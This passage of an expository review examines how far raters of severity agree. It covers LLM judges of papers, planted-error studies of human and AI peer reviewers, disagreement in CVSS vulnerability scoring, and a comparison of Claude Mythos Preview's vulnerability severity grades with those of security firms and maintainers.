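Averaging repeated ratings reduces random variation but does not correct leniency. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts. The standard deviation of a paper's scores averaged only 0.23 points, but the rank correlation between runs was 0.36, probably because different papers' scores were so close together that tiny changes reordered them. On a subset of about 230 papers, the researchers averaged up to five runs and counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance. Kappa with the real decisions stayed at about 0.05 regardless of the number of runs, because averaging left the scores in the same part of the scale.

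*APRES* found that verdicts were consistent when the same model rated papers twice. The scores could still have been unstable, because a verdict changes only if a score crosses the cut-off.

An LLM judge can repeat its own scores almost exactly and still agree much less with another judge. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade how misaligned models' answers were. At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, the judge gave identical scores to 94% of items over three runs. Its ICC with itself was 0.98, but its Krippendorff's alpha with a second LLM judge was 0.63. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues also ran their judge at temperature 0, so its labels may be just as repeatable, but that would not raise its kappa of 0.33 with the researchers.

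## Papers with planted errors of known severity

In planted-error studies, researchers insert errors into a paper, label each one with a severity tier, and send the paper to reviewers who don't know where the errors are. The researchers then count how many errors of each tier the reviewers report. In the Nature-family study and PRISM, by contrast, judges graded objections that reviewers had already raised, so nobody knew beforehand which flaws a paper contained.

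Planting errors removes most doubt about whether an objection is valid, because the researchers know what they changed. But the severity tier is still one team's opinion, and the reviewers usually don't grade the planted errors themselves. These studies therefore measure whether reviewers report severe errors more often than slight ones, and whether those who report them also recommend rejection.

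### Doctored manuscripts at two medical journals

In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote up a fictitious trial of propranolol, a heart drug, as a migraine treatment. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who returned a review, 199 recommended a verdict.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
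|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

On average, the 199 reviewers caught about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Even those who rejected the paper missed six in ten major errors. The paper's results did not support its conclusions, which is one of the most severe flaws a paper can have, and 68% of reviewers did not notice.

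*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger experiment run by the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Over several months, 607 of its reviewers were each sent up to three papers. Each paper described a randomised trial and contained nine major and five minor planted errors. Of the nine major errors, reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

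The reviewers differed a good deal in thoroughness. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 in the number of errors each reviewer caught in the first paper. The figure would have been at most about 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally likely to catch any given error and had caught each error independently of the others.

Reviewers found biased randomization more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject one. Reviewers who saw the flaw may have considered it serious enough to reject the paper. Alternatively, careful readers may find more errors of every kind and also reject more papers. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked the reviewers how much each error had affected their decision.

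The training part of the experiment is weak evidence that reviewers' verdicts can differ without a matching difference in how many errors they find. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared untrained reviewers with a group that attended a workshop and a group that studied a training package at home. On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average and 92% recommended rejection, compared with 2.13 errors and 76% in the untrained group. By the third paper, the difference in errors found was no longer significant after adjustment, but the gap in rejections was as wide as before, at 91% to 74%. The training may have made reviewers harsher about the problems they found as well as better at finding them.

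Reviewers with low counts may also have seen errors they didn't report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had unknowingly reviewed a doctored *BMJ* paper recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted them. A reviewer who considers one flaw fatal has little reason to list the rest, so a severe error can lower the count. This can't be the main reason for the differences between reviewers, though, because those who rejected the papers reported more errors than those who didn't.

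### 357 errors at three levels

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI reviewers, with errors at three levels of severity: subtle, clear and blatant. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and used a language model to propose the errors. They made three corrupted copies of each paper, each with four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in an equation and one of a general kind. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each level of severity. One paper had too few equations, so there were 357 errors in total instead of 360. They also included a clean copy of each paper to measure how often reviewers raised false alarms.

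| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A cited value of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A finding about some particle channels becomes one about all of them | An upper bound becomes a lower bound |
| Number | 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract | 290,000 galaxies become 29,000 | Two shares of a whole add up to 115% |
| Equation | One term changes sign | A product replaces a sum | A quantity with units joins terms without any |
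| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The text mentions checks that appear nowhere in the paper | The abstract contradicts the body |

Six of the twelve reviewers were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run once with a one-sentence prompt and once with a long, structured one. Two others were configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Another was Skepthical, a system Zubeldia and colleagues built, which looks up cited papers and checks calculations with software. The remaining three were publicly available AI reviewers, two of which found almost nothing. The next table shows the average for the other ten.

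| Errors found | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Astrophysics* | | | |
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Equations | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| *Machine learning* | | | |
| Citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Equations | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

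Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that detection rises with severity for every capable system. Their statistical tests only partly support this. The upward trend is significant in four of the eight combinations of error type and field: citations in both fields, and numbers and equations in machine learning. Blatant errors were easier to find, but reviewers found clear errors, the benchmark's middle level, no more often than subtle ones, its lowest. Averaged over the four error types, they found 38% of clear errors and 41% of subtle ones in astrophysics, and 51% of each in machine learning.

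Whether an error was caught depended more on the reviewer than on the error's severity level. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 caught all 15 of the blatant numerical errors in astrophysics. Gemini caught only 6 numerical errors of any level, so it must have missed at least 9 of the blatant ones.

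Good reviewers also found different errors. Skepthical and Claude Code with the structured prompt were two of the best systems in astrophysics, but the correlation between the errors they found was only 0.27. For errors in citations and numbers, the correlation was about 0.04, so knowing that one system had found an error barely helped predict whether the other had.

Unlike the letter writer, the AI reviewers don't seem to have stopped after a severe error. They found 50% of errors when the worst other error in the same copy was clear and 45% when it was blatant, a difference that could be due to chance. But every copy contained four errors, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have found more if each error had been alone.

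### Easy to see or damaging to the conclusion

The benchmark's levels mostly describe how large and visible a discrepancy is, but a reviewer who calls an objection fatal usually means that it invalidates the paper's conclusion.

Two of the benchmark's examples show how far apart these meanings can be. In one "blatant" error, the abstract refers to 140 dwarf galaxies, while the body analyses 14 and a table lists all 14. A reader would recognize the slip and correct it. In one "subtle" error, a single changed character makes a sum start at 0 instead of 1. Each term is divided by the square of its position, so the first term now divides by zero, and anyone who used the formula as printed would get no finite answer.

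None of these edits changes the underlying research, either. The astronomers still studied 14 galaxies, and their calculations presumably used the correct formula. A missing control group is a different sort of problem, because correcting the text can't supply the comparison. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately exclude missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of significance because these have no clear right answer. The biased randomization in the *BMJ* papers was closer to what reviewers usually mean by a major flaw.

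If a level describes how visible an error is, higher detection at higher levels mainly confirms that the labels work. It doesn't show that AI reviewers put the most important problems first. The general errors are an exception because their lowest level consists of typos and formatting slips, which are trivial but easy to spot. Reviewers of the machine-learning papers found 71.1% of these but only 45.2% of the clear errors, which included methods that contradicted the results and evidence that did not exist. Detection of general errors therefore followed visibility rather than importance.

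The levels also can't be compared across types of error. Zubeldia and colleagues designed them to be consistent only within each type, and in astrophysics the reviewers found subtle numerical errors more than twice as often as blatant citation errors. A reader can see a contradiction between two numbers on the page, but may need to know or open another paper to catch a misreported source. A reader familiar with the field could reject from memory 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning and 4 in astrophysics.

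*PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), another planted-error benchmark, separates errors that can be identified within one section from those that require comparing sections. This distinction describes how hard an error is to find more directly than a severity label does, but it doesn't measure how much the error matters.

An audit of two AI reviewers supports the same conclusion. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and checked that each was detectable, usually because the original fact still appeared elsewhere in the paper. Alharbi did not grade the errors by severity, but they differed in how much they changed the paper's message. The two reviewers, the open-weight models Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors.

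Pixtral-Large did best on invalid statistical claims, finding 67% when it received only the text and 71% when it also received the figures. In a typical case, Alharbi added "p = 0.08" to a sentence that called a result significant. The sentence contradicts itself by the usual threshold of 0.05, so a reviewer can catch the error without checking the rest of the paper. Neither model found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising. Reversed trends mislead readers more than invalid statistical claims do, and Zubeldia's team would probably have called many of them blatant.

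Both models are much weaker than the best ones in the Zubeldia benchmark, so 12.1% is a poor guide to what current AI reviewers can find. Changing the instructions raised detection in both studies. When Alharbi told the models to cross-check numbers, figures and references, detection rose to 22.2%. In the Zubeldia benchmark, replacing Claude Code's one-sentence prompt with the structured one raised detection in astrophysics from 28.8% to 61.0%. The errors were equally severe under both prompts, which is another reason not to assume that a reviewer who doesn't mention a problem considers it minor.

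### Judges with and without an answer key

Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three LLM judges from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) to check the reviews for the planted errors. Each judge received a review and a record of the planted errors, and decided for each error whether the review had reported it.

A second panel, with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Gemini 3 Flash, judged general complaints about the clean copies. Its judges had the paper but no list of errors, and they classified each complaint as a real issue, a false alarm or ambiguous. The table gives the correlation between pairs of judges when their verdicts are reduced to two categories.

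| Question for the judges | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the review report this planted error? | 0.90–0.91 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Is this unlisted complaint a real issue? | 0.32–0.58 | 0.37–0.53 |

Cohen's kappa was almost the same as the correlation in every case, so differences in the judges' leniency don't explain the gap between the panels.

Suppose someone changes the number of volunteers in the breathing study's abstract from 60 to 600. A judge with an answer key knows which number is wrong and only has to check whether the review mentions it. This means comparing two short texts, which requires little knowledge of anxiety research.

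Suppose a reviewer of the unaltered paper complains that 60 volunteers are too few. A judge without a key has to work out what the study claims, how precise its results are and what is normal in the field, and also decide how serious a shortcoming must be to count as a real issue. Two judges may agree that a larger sample would have been better, but one may call the complaint a minor but real issue while the other dismisses it. Their disagreement appears in the data as one about validity, although it is partly about severity.

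Some of the gap may also come from skew, since the second panel dismissed only about 3% of general complaints from the stronger reviewers as false alarms. If each judge dismissed 3%, and the correlations compare false alarms with everything else, two judges without a key agreed on 96% to 98% of complaints, at least as often as the roughly 96% for judges with a key. Agreement on the rarer verdict shows the difference more clearly. On the same assumptions, when one judge without a key dismissed a complaint, another would have done the same only 34% to 59% of the time. When a judge with the key credited a detection, another agreed about 94% of the time.

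Human raters showed a similar contrast in the *BMJ* experiment. Two researchers independently counted the planted major errors that each review identified, with an ICC of 0.91. Schroter and colleagues report an ICC of 0.65 when two editors rated the overall quality of the same reviews. The raters with a list agreed more closely, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because one is for a count and the other for a quality score.

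Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. One of the benchmark's authors judged the same 132 decisions as the LLM panel for a single astrophysics paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with it on 127 (a kappa of 0.91). In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the human rejected. This suggests the panel was slightly lenient, but one paper and one annotator are too few to show by how much. In Alharbi's audit, a single LLM judge with an answer key matched a human on 92.1% of 63 decisions.

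Software can sometimes check whether an objection is correct even when no error was planted. When an AI reviewer objected to a number in a clean paper, Zubeldia and colleagues had a model turn the objection into a calculation and ran it in Python. This can settle an objection that percentages don't add up. If the objection is that a study has too few volunteers, a calculation can show how uncertain the result is, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

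## Severity scores for software vulnerabilities, by people and by Claude

Planting an error settles whether an objection is valid, but someone still has to choose its severity label. People in software security have tried to leave less of that choice to the grader. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do harm, so a vulnerability report is an objection to the program. Many security teams grade these reports with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which the grader answers eight narrow questions and a formula turns the answers into a severity score. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, intends the score to be the same no matter who does the grading.

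### Eight questions and a formula

Most of the research on consistency concerns version 3.1, which has these eight *metrics*:

| Metric | What the grader decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close an attacker has to be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low, High |
| Privileges Required | How much access the attacker must already have | None, Low, High |
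| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None, Required |
| Scope | Whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information leaks | None, Low, High |
| Integrity | How much information the attacker can alter | None, Low, High |
| Availability | How badly the component's operation suffers | None, Low, High |

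Every answer has a fixed numerical value. If Scope is unchanged and there is some impact, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Scope has changed, the impact part has a slightly different formula and the total is multiplied by 1.08. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. A score of 0 means no severity.

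One of FIRST's examples is a 2009 flaw in Adobe Acrobat. The official answers are Local attack vector, Low complexity, no privileges required, user interaction required, Unchanged scope, and High for all three kinds of impact. The impact part is 5.87 and the exploitability part is 1.83, which gives a score of 7.8. The next table shows the score if a grader answers the Attack Vector or Scope question differently.

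| | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| Network | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

A grader who disagrees with only one of the official answers to these two questions still puts the flaw in its official tier, but one who disagrees with both rates it Critical.

### What 196 users disagreed about

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each scored four of eight security issues from short written descriptions. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users had called troublesome. The last column of the table shows the chance that two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer, calculated from the reported shares.

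| Metric | Security issue | Most common answer | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | 58% |
| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 52% |
| Attack Vector | A banking app | Network, about 60% | 46% |
| User Interaction | Website flaw that needs a prepared link | Required, 76% | 64% |
| User Interaction | Website flaw that affects any visitor | Required, 58% | 51% |
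| Scope | Each of five issues | Unchanged, about 60% | 52% |

For the second website flaw, participants disagreed about whether visiting a page counts as interaction. In FIRST's published examples, it does, but many participants evidently didn't know that or didn't accept it.

The results for Scope were worse. The correct answer was Changed for two of the five issues and Unchanged for the other three, but about 60% of participants chose Unchanged for each issue. Most participants were therefore wrong about the two Changed issues, and kappa across the five would be close to zero because the answers barely distinguished one issue from another. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to tossing ten coins, which roughly fits the 52% chance that two participants would agree.

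Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of answers with the spread expected from random answering. It was 0.75 for the banking app and at most 0.33 for everything else, even though two people were least likely to give the same answer about the banking app. The coefficient treats answers as evenly spaced points on a scale, so disagreements between neighbouring answers lower it less than disagreements between distant ones. Those who disagreed about the app mostly chose Network and Adjacent, which are neighbours, while those who disagreed about Chrome chose Network and Local, which are two steps apart. Quadratic weights have the same effect on kappa.

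Neither years of using CVSS nor attending FIRST's training course had a detectable effect on how many answers participants got right. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. When participants were asked what the Availability metric covers, 57% included the availability of data, which the documents exclude, and 38% gave the correct answer.

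Two of the eight issues were arguably not vulnerabilities. One was a missing protective setting, and the other was a server that reveals its version number. Neither does damage by itself, and under the CVSS rules a flaw that does no damage scores 0. Only 7.1% and 9.2% of participants gave the two issues that score. One participant thought the calculated score was too high and deliberately chose a wrong Attack Vector to bring it down to Low. A grader who already has a tier in mind can thus choose answers that produce it, and the score then adds no information beyond that tier.

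### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants scored two of the same issues again, along with two that were new to them.

| Issue scored twice | Same tier | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website flaw that affects any visitor | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protective setting | 12 | 8 | 7 |
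| Total | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these participants (40 people) changed a severity rating. This figure appears to include anyone who changed at least one of their two ratings. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

The changes seem to come from many participants, not just a careless few. If every participant had been equally likely to change the rating of a given issue, and had changed each rating independently, about 40 people would have changed at least one. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, so the participants had not become harsher or milder as a group. This is random scatter within individual graders, like the inconsistency Schmaling and Gallo found when grant reviewers rescored the same summaries two weeks later.

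Participants matched their own earlier tier 57% of the time, which is probably less often than people would in ordinary work. Wunder's team chose the website flaw and the Acrobat flaw for the follow-up because participants had disagreed more about them than about similar ones, and the other two issues fit the scale badly. People at work also know more about a vulnerability than a paragraph can tell them. Still, two different people may agree even less often, since they don't share the same grading habits. GPT-4o's severity ratings of usability flaws, on a different scale, matched across sessions about as often as the participants' tiers did.

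The three metrics under study can't explain all of these changes. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives the website flaw a score of 5.4. If a grader keeps the NVD's answers on the other six metrics, every combination of User Interaction and Scope produces a score between 4.6 and 6.4, which is Medium. The 13 people who changed tier must therefore have answered some other metric differently from the NVD at least once.

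The most likely candidates are Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and the three impact metrics, which the researchers left out because these metrics depend heavily on how and where people run the software. Participants complained about missing context 67 times for the impact metrics, 18 times for Attack Complexity and 16 times for Privileges Required, but only 20 times for the three studied metrics combined.

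### Why the formula did not settle it

A formula gives the same score whenever the answers are the same, but graders can still answer differently. If two graders agreed on each of the eight questions 90% of the time, independently, they would agree on all eight only 43% of the time. They would agree on the tier more often, since many sets of answers lead to the same tier.

Professional scoring bodies don't reach 90% agreement. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck* (2026) compares NVD's answers on 40 vulnerabilities with those of VulnCheck, a security company. The two matched on 243 of 320 answers, or 75.9%.

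FIRST responded by rewriting the questions. Version 4, released in 2023, drops Scope and asks separately about harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. It splits Attack Complexity into two metrics and adds a middle answer to User Interaction for cases where the user only does something ordinary, such as visiting a page. These changes address the metrics that caused trouble in the survey. But graders now answer eleven questions instead of eight, and FIRST's CVSS working group still needed several meetings after the release to clarify User Interaction.

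Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a larger change, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. A team that runs the affected software answers questions such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, how exposed its own system is, and what an attack would do to its work or to people's safety. The answers lead to an action, such as waiting for the next scheduled update or patching immediately.

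Under SSVC, a hospital and a games company can reach different results for the same flaw and both be right, so some disagreements no longer count as errors. Two analysts in the same hospital still have to agree on every branch of the tree, because one different answer can change the action and there is no numerical score to average out small differences.

### When two organizations score the same vulnerability

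Several hundred organizations, including software vendors and security researchers, can issue CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, and publish CVSS scores with them. The NVD often publishes its own score too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the two scores for 44,180 vulnerabilities and asked the organizations why the scores differed.

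The scores differed for 26,931 of them, about 61%. That figure is probably too high for all vulnerabilities, because the NVD may not add its own score when it agrees with the issuer's. Another 27,942 had only the issuer's score. If all of those count as agreements, the share drops to 37%.

Different scores can fall in the same tier. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Four organizations and a pair of analysts who had tested the flaw produced four different sets of answers, disagreeing about Attack Complexity and Privileges Required. Under the formula, these answers give scores from 7.5 to 8.6, all in the High tier. In another case, the NVD and the issuer disagreed only about User Interaction, which was enough to put their scores in different tiers.

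Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the impact metrics were major sources of disagreement, and Privileges Required was a common one among the largest issuers. Except for User Interaction, these are the metrics that Wunder and colleagues had set aside as too dependent on context.

Zhang and colleagues took their findings to the NVD, six issuers and seven other experts, and sorted the explanations into eight causes:

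- Organizations run the software in different settings, so a flaw really is less severe for some of them.
- They classify the type of flaw or the affected product differently.
- Issuers explain only their unusual answers.
- Someone submits wrong or incomplete data.
- The public description is too thin to support an answer.
- The issuer has information that the NVD lacks.
- A flaw allows several kinds of attack, and organizations score different ones.
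- The CVSS specification is ambiguous.

Only the last of these causes is a fault of the scale itself. Thin descriptions and unequal information each contributed to five of the twelve cases that Zhang and colleagues present. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the counts don't show how common each cause is. NVD analysts said they may assume the worst case when information is missing. Two competent graders can therefore follow the same rules and reach different tiers because one has information the other lacks.

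Disagreement was also more likely when the issuer published its score first than when the NVD did. The odds were about eight times as high in the regression's baseline case and 2.7 times as high for software vendors. Issuers that score second may adopt the NVD's answers. But the NVD also has more reason to publish a second score when it disagrees with the first, so the regression can't show how much seeing one score influences the next scorer.

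Individual organizations were also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues grouped vulnerabilities for which Microsoft had published the same description, type of flaw and product. In 75 of 159 groups, Microsoft's answers differed between vulnerabilities. Cisco's differed in 4 of 41 groups. Some of these differences may be justified, since companies reuse template descriptions for flaws that aren't identical.

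Both agreement with the NVD and the descriptions seem to have improved since the start of 2025. The share of issuers that typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%, and the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. But the comparison with the NVD counts every vulnerability without a separate NVD score as an agreement, so the drop to 16% could partly reflect the NVD rescoring fewer vulnerabilities.

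These differences also affect software that learns to grade, because a model trained on one organization's grades partly learns that organization's habits. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to predict CVSS answers from descriptions, its accuracy on User Interaction fell by about 40% on vulnerabilities from one issuer, Wordfence.

### Claude's grades and the security firms' grades

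In 2026 Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for vulnerabilities on a large scale. The model grades the severity of each finding as critical, high, medium or low. Outside security firms then check many of the findings and grade them again. Some of the maintainers, the people responsible for the software's code, also grade findings. Together they produce more than twice as many pairs of severity grades as the Nature-family study.

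In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported the first figures in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Outside experts had given the same severity grade as Claude in 89% of 198 reports, and a grade within one level in 98%. The 89% is more informative, because coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale.

A month later, reviewers agreed with Claude's severity ratings less often. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and that reviewers had since checked. Six outside firms did nearly all of the checking. The reviewers judged 1,587 findings (90.6%) to be real vulnerabilities and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The 62.4% is a share of all the findings, including the invalid ones. Of the valid findings, reviewers confirmed 69% as high or critical and lowered the other 31% to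 medium or low. In April, they had changed only 11% of grades in either direction.

By November the agreement looked excellent again. Anthropic (2026) published a full comparison on its disclosure dashboard, covering 1,868 findings that firms had reviewed.

| Claude's grade | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
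| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same grade in 88.0% of cases and were within one level of each other in 97.9%. Kappa is 0.78, more than twice the 0.31 that pairs of scientists reached on the significance of criticisms of Nature-family papers. Agreement is weaker in the top tier, where firms confirmed only 170 of Claude's 302 critical grades (56%). When a firm chose critical, Claude had done so too in 90% of cases.

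The table leaves out most of the downgrades that reviewers had made by May. It includes only findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what the company has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so a finding that a firm downgrades to medium is less likely to appear. By May, reviewers had moved 493 valid findings from high or critical to a lower level, but the November table contains only 57 such cases. At least 436 are missing, apart from any that a firm has since regraded or that Anthropic's own staff had reviewed.

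Adding those 436 back would reduce exact agreement from 88% to 71%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the table covers fewer than a third of the about 6,000 findings the firms had confirmed by November, but 88% is not a fair estimate of how often a firm agrees with Claude. Agreement on the 198 reports from April may also be inflated, because Anthropic was sending its most severe findings to human reviewers first.

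### Grades from the maintainers

Maintainers agreed with Claude less than the firms did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings on the ledger that both Claude and maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. These percentages imply that maintainers upheld between 47% and 56% of Claude's high and critical grades, depending on how many of its lower grades they raised to high or critical. Garrity doesn't say how many findings the percentages cover. He works for VulnCheck, which sells tools for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first.

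Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives exact counts for a smaller set of 27 findings with published CVEs. It uses figures compiled by Echo, another security vendor, to compare Claude's grades with those from independent CVSS scoring and from the maintainers.

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
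| Independent scorers and maintainers | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The grades differed for 14 of the 27, and Claude's was too high in 13 of those. Only one of the eight it graded critical kept that grade. The grades matched exactly in 48% of cases, and kappa works out to 0.16. If disagreements in either direction were equally likely, a split as lopsided as 13 to 1 would occur about once in 550 samples.

### Selection on high grades

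Two equally strict judges can also produce a lopsided split if someone selects the findings by one judge's grades. Suppose both judges grade the same 1,000 findings. Each calls 100 critical, and 60 of those are the same findings. If the second judge sees only the first judge's 100 critical findings, the second rates 40 of them lower and none higher, so the first appears to exaggerate. If the roles are reversed, the second appears to exaggerate by the same amount.

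Anthropic's reviews focused on findings that Claude had rated high or critical. By May, these made up 27% of Claude's 23,019 candidate findings but about 92% of those that reviewers had checked.

Selection could explain a gap as large as the one Garrity found. Suppose Claude and the maintainers would each rate 27% of all findings high or critical, with a kappa of 0.31 between them, like the scientists in the Nature-family study. Maintainers would then confirm 27% + 0.31 × 73%, or about 50%, of Claude's high and critical grades. That is within the range of 47% to 56%, even though neither side is harsher in this example.

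Testing whether Claude overstates severity requires looking at the findings it rated lower. If Claude and the firms were equally strict, upgrades from medium or low would balance downgrades from high or critical across all findings. Reviewers downgraded 31% of the valid high and critical findings, so to balance that they would have to upgrade about 11% of the others. In the November table, firms raised 38 of Claude's 438 medium and low grades (8.7%) to high or critical. Severe findings are overrepresented in the ledger, so the share among all findings is probably smaller. This suggests some overstatement, but much less than the 13-to-1 split does. The estimate also combines two sets of data that Anthropic selected differently.

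The same selection affects projections. In May, Anthropic multiplied 6,202 high and critical candidates by the 62.4% confirmation rate and expected nearly 3,900 to be confirmed as high or critical. This estimate allows for downgrades but not for upgrades among the other 16,817.

### What maintainers know

Two of the downgrades show how knowledge of the software can change a grade. Claude gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal, a system for coordinating computing tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, which is Low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could reach only certain data. For a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, Claude chose critical, an outside firm chose high and the maintainers chose medium, again because an attacker would already need powerful access. These disagreements are mostly about the CVSS metrics for Privileges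 Required and impact, which human organizations also disagree about.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the firms' lower grades. Maintainers often have project-specific severity rules, which the firms take into account but Claude doesn't have when it grades. This fits the MinIO case, where the grade fell at each step towards the people who knew the software best. It doesn't fully explain the November table, where firms raised 35 of Claude's medium grades and lowered only 2. Missing context of this kind should have led firms to lower more of them. Some downgrades from medium to low may be missing because the ledger favours severe findings.

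Claude and its reviewers may also have used different standards. Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives three sets of severity grades but none of the CVSS answers behind them. With those answers, anyone could check whether Claude and a maintainer disagreed about the access an attacker needs, the damage, or only the cutoff between high and critical. If Claude overstated severity by a constant amount, its scores would be easier to correct than if all three disagreements were mixed together.

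### Whether reviewers saw Claude's grade first

Reviewers who see an earlier grade may stay close to it, as the NIH panels and NeurIPS committees did when their members saw one another's opinions. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude's grade goes onto the report before any external review. Anthropic describes the reviewers' task as reproducing the problem and *re-assessing* its severity, which suggests they start from Claude's grade. It doesn't mention hiding that grade from them. The firms' agreement with Claude is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who graded separately.

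By May, reviewers had downgraded 31% of the valid high and critical findings, so they evidently didn't just copy Claude's grade. But the grade could still strongly influence them on close calls, where they have no firm view. Having people grade a random sample of findings from all four levels without seeing Claude's grades would remove both this influence and the selection on high grades.

Maintainers have a different incentive. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, unless a patch comes sooner. It generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer who chooses medium instead of high gets 15 more days before publication. These deadlines apply only to reports from January 2027 onwards, so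 they can't explain the 2026 grades, but they could make later ones harder to interpret.

The maintainers' grades also leave out the findings they rejected. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if a firm confirms the bug, even if the maintainer declines to fix it because it lies outside the project's security concerns. A maintainer who thinks a bug is harmless may never grade its severity, so Garrity's percentages can omit the strongest disagreements. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He confirmed six as low severity and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. A comparison of severity grades could not include those 19.

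## Risk-of-bias ratings in medicine before and after clearer instructions

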